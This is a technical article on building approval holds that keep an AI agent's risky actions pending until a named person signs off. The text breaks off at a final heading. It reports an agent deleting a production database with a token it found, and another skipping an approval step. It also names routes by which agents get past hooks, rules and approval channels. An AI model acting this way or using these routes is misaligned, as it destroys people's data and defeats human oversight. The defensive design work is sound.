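# Designing a checkpoint that holds an AI agent's action until a named person decides

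## What it means to hold an agent's action for a human

An approval checkpoint is software that stores an action an AI agent has requested and waits for a person to decide whether to carry it out. Organisations use checkpoints for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting data, paying an invoice or changing a system that customers are using. An agent can request one of these actions at any hour and within seconds of starting work, and may describe it incorrectly.

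### The loop, and where it can stop

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. The model only produces text. Ordinary software sends it the task, a list of the operations it may request, and the form each request must take. The model replies with an answer or a *tool call*, a structured request to run one named operation with given arguments, such as "delete volume" with the volume's identifier. The software runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step.

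A checkpoint fits between the tool call and its execution. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude models never run anything on their own. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents that either the developer's application or the AWS platform executes the tools called by the models it hosts. A tool call therefore has no effect until some program acts on it, and a developer can make that program wait.

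Where a tool runs determines who can make it wait for a person's decision. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines and usually return results without the developer handling the execution. A company can add a checkpoint before a client tool runs by changing its own code, but with a server tool its main choice is whether to enable it.

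Some tools can also do much more than their names suggest. A shell tool lets the agent run operating system commands, so a single tool call might list a folder, or it might contact a cloud provider and delete a database. A checkpoint that screens only for an operation named "delete volume" will miss a shell command with the same effect. Placing the checkpoint at the service that would carry out the action solves this, because every deletion there goes through the same operation.

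### Three ways of asking first

Coding agents commonly ask whoever is running the session to approve an action. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for scientific computing, in which the agent shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it works freely inside the user's project folders but must ask before it writes elsewhere or submits a computing job. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. Asking the user suits a scientist whose own files and computing allocation are at stake, but it suits a company less well when the user has no authority over the system that the action would change. People also tire of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93%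 of them, though we can't tell from this figure how many should have been refused.

An *automated reviewer* is a model or rule set that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer to allow an action. Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through about nine (17%), a rough estimate given the small sample. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary traffic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent. Anthropic does not recommend auto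 mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

A *hold* is the state in which software stores a requested action and does not execute it until a person decides or a time limit passes. The software sends the request to a named person with authority over what is at risk, wherever that person is, and keeps it open after the session that produced it ends. According to *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, requests for input that a user answers on the spot typically take minutes, while an approval step in Cloudflare's Workflows service can wait for months without keeping an agent running.

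These arrangements are easy to combine. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If the agent is running unattended, auto mode shuts the process down instead, because nobody is there to answer a prompt in the session. A hold can handle this case by keeping the action pending until a named person decides.

### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, an agent that cleans up a company's storage submits a request at 14:00 on a Tuesday to delete three volumes, which are units of disk space that a server uses like drives. Together they hold 2.4 TB of data from a customer who has left. The newest backup is 26 hours old. The named approver is the storage lead. The billing service still uses one of the volumes, but the agent's summary omits this.

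An agent could do this without malice. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons agents do damage, and gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource belongs only to its task. If the deletion goes through, billing loses a working volume, and a restore would bring back its contents as of noon on Monday, without anything the service had written since.

The request can pass through these states:

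```
requested -> held -> approved -> executed -> recorded
                  -> changed  -> held again, as edited
                  -> refused  -> recorded
                  -> expired  -> recorded
```

The agent requests a deletion by issuing a tool call with three volume identifiers. The surrounding software checks the call against the company's rules and finds that volume deletions need a person's decision.

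When an action is held, the software writes a *held request*, a stored record of the action's exact arguments, the approver and the deadline, and notifies the storage lead. The volumes stay as they are. The agent may do other work or shut down, since the record does not depend on it. Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which a model writes short programs that call tools, shows one way to resume the work. The system stores the pending call and stops the program. After approval, it reruns the program from the top, takes the results of completed calls from its log, and executes the pending call.

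A held request can be approved, changed, refused or left to expire. If the storage lead approves it, the approval covers only those three identifiers. This is called *binding* because it ties the approval to the exact action shown, and any later change voids the approval. If the storage lead instead notices the billing volume and removes it, deleting the other two is a different action that needs its own approval, even if the same person gives it a moment later. A refusal ends the request, ideally with a reason that the software passes back to the agent. If nobody answers by the request's *expiry*, the software closes it and no one can approve it any more. An agent that still needs the deletion has to submit a new request with up-to-date facts.

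After approval, a deletion still needs *release*, the step that lets a held action execute. The *executor*, a separate service that holds the storage credentials, then carries out the action. It must do so within the *approval validity*, the period during which the approval still counts.

The checkpoint's log records what the agent asked for, who decided and when, and what the executor did, including a deletion that failed halfway. Cloudflare's sample code has a table for this, with columns for the decision, the person, the time and the reason. The table accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions, so a request that ran out of time would leave no row. A company copying the sample should add a value for expiry, because a run of unanswered requests is an early sign that the approver is overloaded or away.

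### What makes it a hold

Three requirements separate a hold from a pause with a button on it.

The first is a *named approver*, an identified individual (not a group or shared channel) with authority to decide the request. If the deletion request goes to a channel with twelve members, each can assume that someone else has looked at it, and whoever clicks first may know nothing about billing. The name also has to come from a verified login. In Cloudflare's sample interface, the approve button passes the word "admin" as plain text, so the log would record whatever name the caller supplied. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but it would defeat the purpose of the column in a live system. A hold also needs a *deputy*, a second named person who receives the request if the first does not answer in time.

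A hold also needs a time limit, to prevent approvals based on outdated information. The facts in the storage request date from 14:00 on Tuesday. By Friday another service may have started using one of the volumes, and an approval given then would rely on information three days old. If nobody answers within the limit, the request closes and the agent does not take the action. Developers have to set this limit themselves. Cloudflare's Workflows can wait for years, and the seven days in its sample code is a value the developer chooses.

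Finally, the agent must have no means of releasing the action. Otherwise it could call the approval function directly, use a credential that makes approval unnecessary, or loosen the rules that decide when it has to ask. Thareja and colleagues encountered this last possibility while running their system. They required confirmation for every write outside the user's project folders, because an unconfirmed write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. The barrier has to be in software and credentials that the agent cannot reach, so a written instruction to the agent is not enough.

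### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent destroyed production data without asking anyone. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported the case for ABC News, drawing on public posts by Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and a statement from Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting the Railway volume that held the live database. Crane said the deletion took about nine seconds and described thirty hours of disruption.

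In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the deletion, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave full access to the customer's Railway account. The agent used the token to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the programming interface ran it immediately. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Crane first believed his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway later restored the data, within 30 minutes of its chief executive's contact with Crane. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree that nobody asked for the deletion and nobody had to confirm it.

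PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's project configuration, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane proposed requiring a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is a weaker check, because an agent that can send the delete command can also type a name. The agent can't answer a message sent to a person's phone, as long as it has no access to the phone's messages.

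A hold would have turned the nine-second deletion into a pending request, but only if it was in the right place. If PocketOS had held calls to a dedicated "delete volume" tool, the agent's direct command would have bypassed the hold. A hold on Railway's side would have caught the command. Giving only an executor a token that could delete volumes would also have worked, because the agent would have found no such token on the machine and could only have filed a request. That arrangement depends on nobody leaving another powerful token where the agent can find it, and the token in this case was in a file that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes as unrelated to the agent's task.

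A hold would not have guaranteed a refusal either. When asked afterwards for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such statements are weak evidence of what went on inside the model, but a request with that description would have looked harmless, and the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. An approver with no other information might well have said yes, just as the storage lead might after reading only the agent's summary.

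The token would also still have had too much access, and there would still have been no way to undo the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the programming interface can now be reversed for 48 hours. This protects a customer even when a person approves the wrong deletion, as long as somebody notices in time. Railway also documents a command for deleting individual files that does not run when an AI agent invokes it, so a human has to do the job. The command does not specify which human should decide, or by when.

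## Choosing which actions to hold

An agent that tidies storage makes dozens of harmless tool calls for every deletion it requests, such as listing volumes, reading their sizes and checking when they were last written to. If a company held all of these calls, the storage lead would spend the day approving them, and the request to delete three volumes would be easy to miss. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions to hold.

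### Four tests

The first test is whether anyone can undo the action. That depends on the system as much as on the action. Deleting a volume through Railway's API became reversible once the company added a 48-hour undo. In the storage case, the 26-hour-old backup would restore the two idle volumes more or less intact, but it would not recover the billing service's latest writes.

The next criterion is impact, meaning how much harm follows if the action is wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by both impact and reversibility. Impact usually depends on the arguments. The same "delete volume" operation can remove an empty test disk or a customer's records, so a rule based only on the operation's name will hold too many actions or too few. Harm can also build up over many small calls. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop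 for critical decisions* therefore advises developers to consider the operation and its target along with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies.

Some actions also have effects outside the organisation. A company can restore a file, but it can't remove an email from a customer's inbox, and it may need the recipient's goodwill to recover a payment. AWS lists financial transactions, data deletion and external communications as operations that need stricter approval than an ordinary write.

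Finally, an action may be harmless in itself but still lack permission. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) calls this an authorization gap. The permission may have come second-hand, the requester's role may not obviously cover the action, or the action may give somebody more access than they had. For example, an instruction to tidy storage covers abandoned volumes but not a disk that the billing service is using, and the agent has no authority to extend the instruction to that disk.

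Software practitioners describe similar limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. Participants were fairly comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access. They were firmest about limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. These are self-reports, and participants may be laxer when they respond to actual requests.

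Some tests matter more than others. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible, but it doesn't need a hold if nobody will miss the file. Unclear authority can justify a hold even when the action is minor and easy to reverse, because nobody entitled to approve the action has done so.

### Sorting actions into four outcomes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent runs them without asking. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person. AWS leaves actions that nobody should approve to a separate filter, which runs before requests reach a reviewer. Safety Sentry, a guard model by Chen and colleagues, instead includes refusal as a category,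 routing each action to execute, ask or refuse.

Combining the two schemes gives four outcomes. Administrators of Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case, can make a comparable choice between allow, warn, require step-up and deny (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*).

| Outcome | What belongs there | Example for the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
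| Run | Reads, and small changes that are easy to reverse | List volumes and their sizes |
| Run and notify | Medium-risk changes with a working undo and someone who will notice in time | Move an idle volume to cheaper storage |
| Hold | Irreversible or costly actions, effects outside the organisation, unclear authority | Delete three volumes |
| Never allow | Actions that no approver should release to an agent | Delete the approval log, or edit the rules that decide what to hold |

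The software should check these rules in a fixed order. Huang and Zhou put deny rules first, then allow rules, and send whatever remains to a person. This order prevents an overly broad allow rule from releasing a forbidden action, and it sends any tool that nobody has classified to a person. Staff may still be allowed to take actions that the agent never can. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, hard denies include sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

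Chen and colleagues offer a usable checklist for when a guard should ask and when it should refuse. It should ask when a safety-critical argument is missing, when authority is unclear, when a single action is irreversible and high-impact, when the target is ambiguous, or when the action assumes a state that nobody has checked. It should refuse data theft, tampering with audit records, credential theft, targeted harm to a person, and bulk deletion or disabling meant to break a service. The storage request meets two of the conditions for asking, since the deletion is hard to reverse and the agent hasn't established that all three volumes are idle.

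Safety Sentry applies this checklist with a small language model, which assigns a probability to each of the three decisions. If refuse is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

```
q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))
run the action if q is at or above the threshold; otherwise ask
```

The company sets the threshold for how confident the guard must be before it acts. The value that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. On 1,436 test actions, the model chose the right outcome 91% of the time. It ran about 5% of the actions it should have asked about and asked unnecessary questions about 5% of those it should have run. On an email service absent from its training, accuracy fell to 85% and unnecessary questions rose to 16%. Two language models wrote the original labels and the researchers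 audited the test set, so these figures measure agreement with the researchers' checklist, and nobody has yet counted the accidents such a guard prevents.

Safety Sentry also failed to refuse about 7% of the actions that belonged in that category, which is too many for a "never" rule that should have no exceptions. AWS also objects to letting a model do the sorting, because if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker can plant text that makes a dangerous action look routine. This objection applies to Safety Sentry, which reads the agent's earlier steps and their results. AWS wants deterministic rules to make the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional input. Deterministic rules are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. A simple way to follow this advice is to let a model move an action from run to hold but never from hold to run.

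### What people do with a stream of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the software asks about nearly everything, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users evidently do object to some requests, although they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently.

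Approval rates can't show how many bad requests got through, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

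This decline is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Fewer prompts alone would not make approvers careful, because they also need requests they can understand.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own systems and would not have suffered from a mistake. A storage lead who would have to explain a billing outage has more reason to read each request, though the experiment did not measure how much difference that makes. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged real sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% with auto mode. A model graded that harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode,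 so some of the gap may come from differences between the people or tasks in each group. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes production changes.

People who tire of prompts also switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of them, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software should not turn it into a permanent rule. AWS advises companies that want standing approvals to limit each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and to keep it revocable. It also advises excluding higher-risk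 operations or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals.

### When "ask" only postpones the decision

One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance, while they are fresh. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

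The rule-writers blocked the least overreach. People who decided every action blocked 59.6% of it, and after adjustment the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time overall once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

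Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide on those actions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, which accounted for 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group. All the private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for those too.

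The participants had no money or data of their own at stake, and the categories were coarse. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't explain why rule-writers approved more at the prompt. Yan also filled up the rule-writing group with later recruits, although the gap was just as large among those assigned at random. In practice, someone writing a company's sorting rules should be suspicious of "hold" as a compromise. If the rule-writer can already tell that an action is acceptable or forbidden, the rule should allow or block it.

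### Working out whether a hold is worth its cost

For the remaining actions, a rough calculation helps. A hold is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

```
hold if   p × L × d   >   cost of review and delay

p = chance that the action is wrong
L = loss if a wrong action goes ahead
d = chance that the approver catches it
```

Suppose that 0.5% of deletion requests like the storage agent's are wrong and that each wrong one costs $400,000. The expected loss is then $2,000 per request, and an approver who catches 60% of bad requests prevents $1,200 of that loss. Fifteen minutes of the storage lead's time costs $30 and delaying the clean-up costs perhaps $200, so the hold costs about $230 and is clearly worthwhile. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented, and the table varies them.

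| Action | p | L | d | Loss averted | Cost of hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete three volumes | 0.5% | $400,000 | 0.6 | $1,200 | $230 | Hold |
| The same, with a tired approver | 0.5% | $400,000 | 0.05 | $100 | $230 | Hold costs more than it saves |
| The same, with a 48-hour undo | 0.5% | $5,000 | 0.6 | $15 | $230 | Run and notify |
| Clear a scratch folder | 2% | $50 | 0.6 | $0.60 | $2 | Run |

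The routine command in the last row is wrong four times as often as the deletion, but reviewing it still isn't worth a minute of anyone's time.

The value of d matters most and is the easiest to overestimate. A rate of 0.6 is close to what Yan measured when people decided every action, and 22 of the 34 people in that group refused to delete the timesheet. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the hold on the storage deletion averts $272 and barely pays for itself. At their 5% rate after 50 prompts, it loses money. An undo also changes the result, because it reduces L to the cost of a short interruption if somebody notices within the 48 hours.

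Nobody will know p precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. With the other figures fixed, the deletion is worth holding if at least about one request in a thousand is wrong. Actions that could close the company or injure someone should wait for a person whatever the average, because the calculation is a poor guide to losses that severe.

The drawbacks of holding actions are also easy to underestimate. Approvers sometimes refuse acceptable actions, and in Yan's group that decided on every action, about 6% of the necessary ones did not go through. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of a customer-service agent in banking. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint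 controls. MongoDB sells to companies that build agents, but the advice is sound. One way to follow it is to write down p, L and d for each category.

### A budget for the approver's attention

The calculation treats each request separately, although every hold uses up some of the attention available for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity C, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%:

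```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C))
```

With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, and 42% got through when 64% of actions were sent. Both figures are high because Turan chose mostly difficult cases. The assumption that reviewers tire directly implies that the best share to send is below 100%. No one has yet fitted such a curve to data from real people approving agent actions.

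An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 filler actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success against a guard that escalated most routine requests. Against a guard that escalated only about a quarter of them, it took roughly 100. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes a fatigue model, finds that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

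No one has measured how many holds per day are safe, so a company has to start from the time its reviewer can spare and adjust. If the storage lead can spare an hour a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the budget is four requests a day. Fifty would be far too many, judging by Anthropic's testers. A very quiet queue is also risky, because people who rarely see a bad request tend to miss one when it comes.

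When requests exceed the budget, the software should keep holding them. The company should then look for the category that takes the most review time relative to the loss it prevents. Adding an undo may let the company move that category to "run and notify", or a narrower rule may let its safe cases run. If all the requests deserve review, the company needs another approver with a separate budget. AWS recommends monitoring the queue's length and checking periodically for signs of fatigue, then adjusting the tiers.

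### The case for leaving it to the automated reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, a model caught 89% of dangerous commands and human testers caught 14%, so it is reasonable to ask why any action should wait for a person. The testers would also have added little to the model's review. They blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

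This argument seems right for the many routine commands in a coding session, where asking people about each one probably adds very little safety. It also has some force for held actions, because an automated reviewer placed before a hold lowers p. Anthropic's earlier, smaller test implied a catch rate of about 83%. If the same rate applied to wrong deletions, p would fall from 0.5% to 0.085%, and the hold would avert an expected $204 in losses at a cost of $230. A company that trusted that rate could drop the hold for this deletion and keep it only for actions that risk larger losses.

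A catch rate measured on one kind of error may not apply to another. In the storage case, neither the user's messages nor the agent's tool calls mention billing, so auto mode's reviewer would have no way to know that one of the volumes is in use. If it catches none of these errors, p stays at 0.5% and the full $1,200 remains at stake. The storage lead can find out who uses a volume. A company could also give the reviewer that information, but someone would first have to realize that the reviewer needs it.

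An automated reviewer also can't supply permission that nobody has given, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent. When it's unclear whether an action is authorized, the request has to go to someone who can authorize it. Automated review therefore works best ahead of a hold, where it can block bad requests that would otherwise take up the approver's time. If the rules require a hold for an action, the automated reviewer should be able to refuse the action but not approve it.

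## Building a hold that the agent cannot release

Writing "ask the storage lead before deleting a volume" in an agent's instructions does not create a hold. The agent will usually comply, but if it fails to ask, the deletion goes ahead.

An agent trying to be helpful may skip asking for approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

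An agent can also lose an instruction when a conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, because the surrounding software then replaces the older part with a summary. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions for that software, advises reloading standing rules from their source after every summary. Reloading keeps a rule in the text the model reads, but the model can still wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

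*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents involving the credentials of coding agents and developers. A recurring weakness was that safeguards ran inside the process they were supposed to restrict, so content that subverted the agent could also disable them. A prompt instruction to wait for a decision has the same weakness, but it can still save time because an agent that expects to wait can gather the relevant facts first.

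### Intercepting the call

Many agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Cursor, let developers add a hook, a piece of code that runs before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification that uses hooks to check every call against written, deterministic rules. The framework waits for the result before it runs the tool. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 trials. The specification also provides for referring an action to a person, but the reference implementation did not yet include this, so a company would have to build the hold itself.

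A hook works only if the framework runs it, which Uchibeke's design assumes. Shell commands can also bypass the hook, so the storage service still needs its own barrier. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend checking each action at the moment of use instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. Once the storage service has its own barrier, the hook is mainly a convenience that turns the agent's call into a request early.

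Coverage can also vary by operating system. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, a commercial gateway between agents and a company's tools. On macOS, AgentPass can route and block coding agents' traffic, but its Windows 11 support focuses on reporting what they do. The same policy may therefore not stop the same actions on both systems.

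### Storing the exact arguments

The checkpoint has to save the action itself, because a language model that repeats a call an hour later may produce a slightly different one. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. After approval, it loads the snapshot and continues from the same point without asking the agent to restate anything. Cloudflare's sample expense workflow similarly checks an expense, waits for approval and then uses the values it saved before the wait.

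The snapshot should contain fixed identifiers. Pan and Hou's tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and look up the matching record. If the storage agent asked to delete "all volumes of the departed customer", that description might match three volumes on Tuesday and four on Thursday. The checkpoint should therefore look up the volume identifiers and their cloud account before it asks anyone for a decision.

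Pan and Hou's system gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval and notifies it when the decision arrives, so one risky action doesn't block the whole session. The reply must make clear that the action has not happened, or the agent may report that it has freed 2.4 TB. If the agent submits the same request again, the checkpoint should return the existing identifier so that the storage lead isn't notified twice.

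Pan and Hou tested their interface on 50 tasks, and the agent succeeded more often with it than with a conventional one. They did not test whether an agent could get around the approval step, so their results support the usability of the design more than its security.

### Keeping the credentials with the executor

The token in the PocketOS case would have let the agent bypass a hold on its own tools. API tokens are usually bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, on any machine. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which a gateway holds all private keys, tokens, certificates and session cookies. The agent receives only permissions tied to its task, and no credential it could copy. AgentPass, a commercial product, similarly keeps the company's tool credentials and issues short-lived tokens for individual tools.

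The executor should run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under a different user account. Moving the token to another folder on the same computer is not enough because, as Joshi points out, a program outside the sandbox can read any file that the user running it can read. The storage provider should also reject deletions from every identity that an agent can use.

The executor now has the power that the agent lacks, so the agent must not be able to direct it. The executor therefore accepts only a request identifier, reads the action from the stored request, and checks the approval itself. Its interface has no field through which the agent could claim that the storage lead has agreed.

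### Taking the answer from a person

An approval must arrive through a channel that the agent can't write to. If the storage lead types "yes" into the conversation where the agent works, the software has to distinguish that message from everything else there, including text the agent has fetched. Under Joshi's rule, text from other agents or outside content never counts as consent. If approval links are sent by email, an agent that can read the approver's mailbox could open one itself. A safer notification links to a separate page where the approver has to authenticate.

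Joshi suggests calling the software's settings and rules endpoints once with a person's credential and once with an agent's, to check that only the person's works. The same test can be used on the approval endpoint.

Refusals need less protection than approvals, because a false refusal leaves the volumes in place. Joshi describes an option that lets an approver refuse a request, but not approve it, from a notification on a locked phone. The approver can then stop a bad request quickly from anywhere.

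Signing in is not enough proof for a high-stakes approval, because an agent that controls the storage lead's browser could press the button in the same session. Tempo's *human authorization in agentic workflows* describes an internal system that requires a physical action for this reason, usually a tap on a Mac's fingerprint reader. A passkey, which is a pair of matching cryptographic keys, can provide the same protection on many devices. The person's device keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

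Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* explains what such a check establishes. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, distinguishes user presence, typically a touch, from user verification, which may involve a PIN, a password or biometrics. A hold should require user verification, because a touch doesn't show who touched the device. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the person understood the request. With face recognition, a laptop camera might recognise the storage lead during ordinary use. The US standards agency NIST requires an explicit action in that situation, such as tapping a button.

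The company also has to protect the process for adding keys. If an agent could register a new passkey under the storage lead's name, or reset the lead's account through a mailbox it can read, the agent's own signature would pass every later check.

### Binding the approval to the action

The storage lead's device signs a digest of the request, which is a short value that a function such as SHA-256 calculates from data. The same data always produces the same digest, and in practice any change produces a different one. Before the executor acts, it recalculates the digest and checks that it matches the signed one. This prevents someone from attaching the signature to a different request, which they could do if the storage lead signed only the word "yes".

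HARP, an open protocol for human approval of agent actions, requires software to write each action in one standard form before calculating its digest. Without this step, two programs might list the same fields in different orders and get different digests for the same action. Ganesan's design feeds the digest into an ordinary passkey signature, so existing devices need no changes. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

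The following pseudocode shows a hold and a release. Each `require` line stops the process and records an error if its condition is false.

```
hold(call, agent):
    action = resolve(call)            # descriptions become identifiers
    request = {
        id:       new_id(),
        agent:    agent,
        action:   action,             # operation, account, all arguments
        approver: approvers_for(action)[0],
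        expiry:   now() + limit(action)
    }
    save(request, state = "held")     # before notifying anyone
    notify(request.approver, request.id)
    return ("held, not executed", request.id)

release(id):                          # runs in the executor
    row = load_and_lock(id)
    require row.state == "approved"
    require id not in used_ids        # the executor's own list
    require now() < row.valid_until
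    require row.signer in approvers_for(row.request.action)
    require signature_ok(row.signature,
                         [digest(row.request), row.valid_until],
                         public_key(row.signer))
    used_ids.add(id)                  # before touching the volumes
    result = run(row.request.action)
    save(id, state = "executed", result)
```

The decision happens between the two functions. The approval service accepts an answer only while the request is held and unexpired, and it saves the signature with the time the approval expires. The list of approvers contains the named approver and the deputy, and it comes from the company's rules, so an agent can't name its own approver in its request.

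Suppose the storage lead approves the three deletions, and a faulty script with database access then adds a fourth volume to the stored request. The identifiers and shortened digests are invented.

```
Approved    delete_volume   vol-101, vol-102, vol-103
            digest 6c1e...

Stored now  delete_volume   vol-101, vol-102, vol-103, vol-104
            digest e25d...

Result      signature does not match, nothing deleted
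```

The executor deletes none of the four volumes. It should not delete even the three that the storage lead approved, because once someone has altered a request, the executor can't detect what else is wrong. A digest alone would not have been enough, since the script could have updated that too, but the script can't produce a new signature without the storage lead's private key.

### The precedent in payment law

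European payment law has a similar rule for remote electronic payments, called dynamic linking (Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389). As Gervais summarises it, the payer must know the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates the code. If a customer approves €800 to one supplier, the code can't authorise €900 or a transfer to another supplier.

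An agent's action often depends on more than the amount and the payee. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. A check limited to the amount and the payee would miss a change to the address alone, so the digest for a held request should cover every argument.

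Binding has limits too. The signature proves which request the person signed, but a faulty approval page could have displayed something else. Gervais therefore recommends that the page take its critical details from the same structured description that the executor will enforce. The digest also does not reflect changes outside the request. If the billing service starts using vol-102 after the approval, the identifier stays the same and the signature remains valid. The executor can catch this by checking with the storage provider just before deletion whether any service has the volumes attached.

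### What HAPS and Oracle provide

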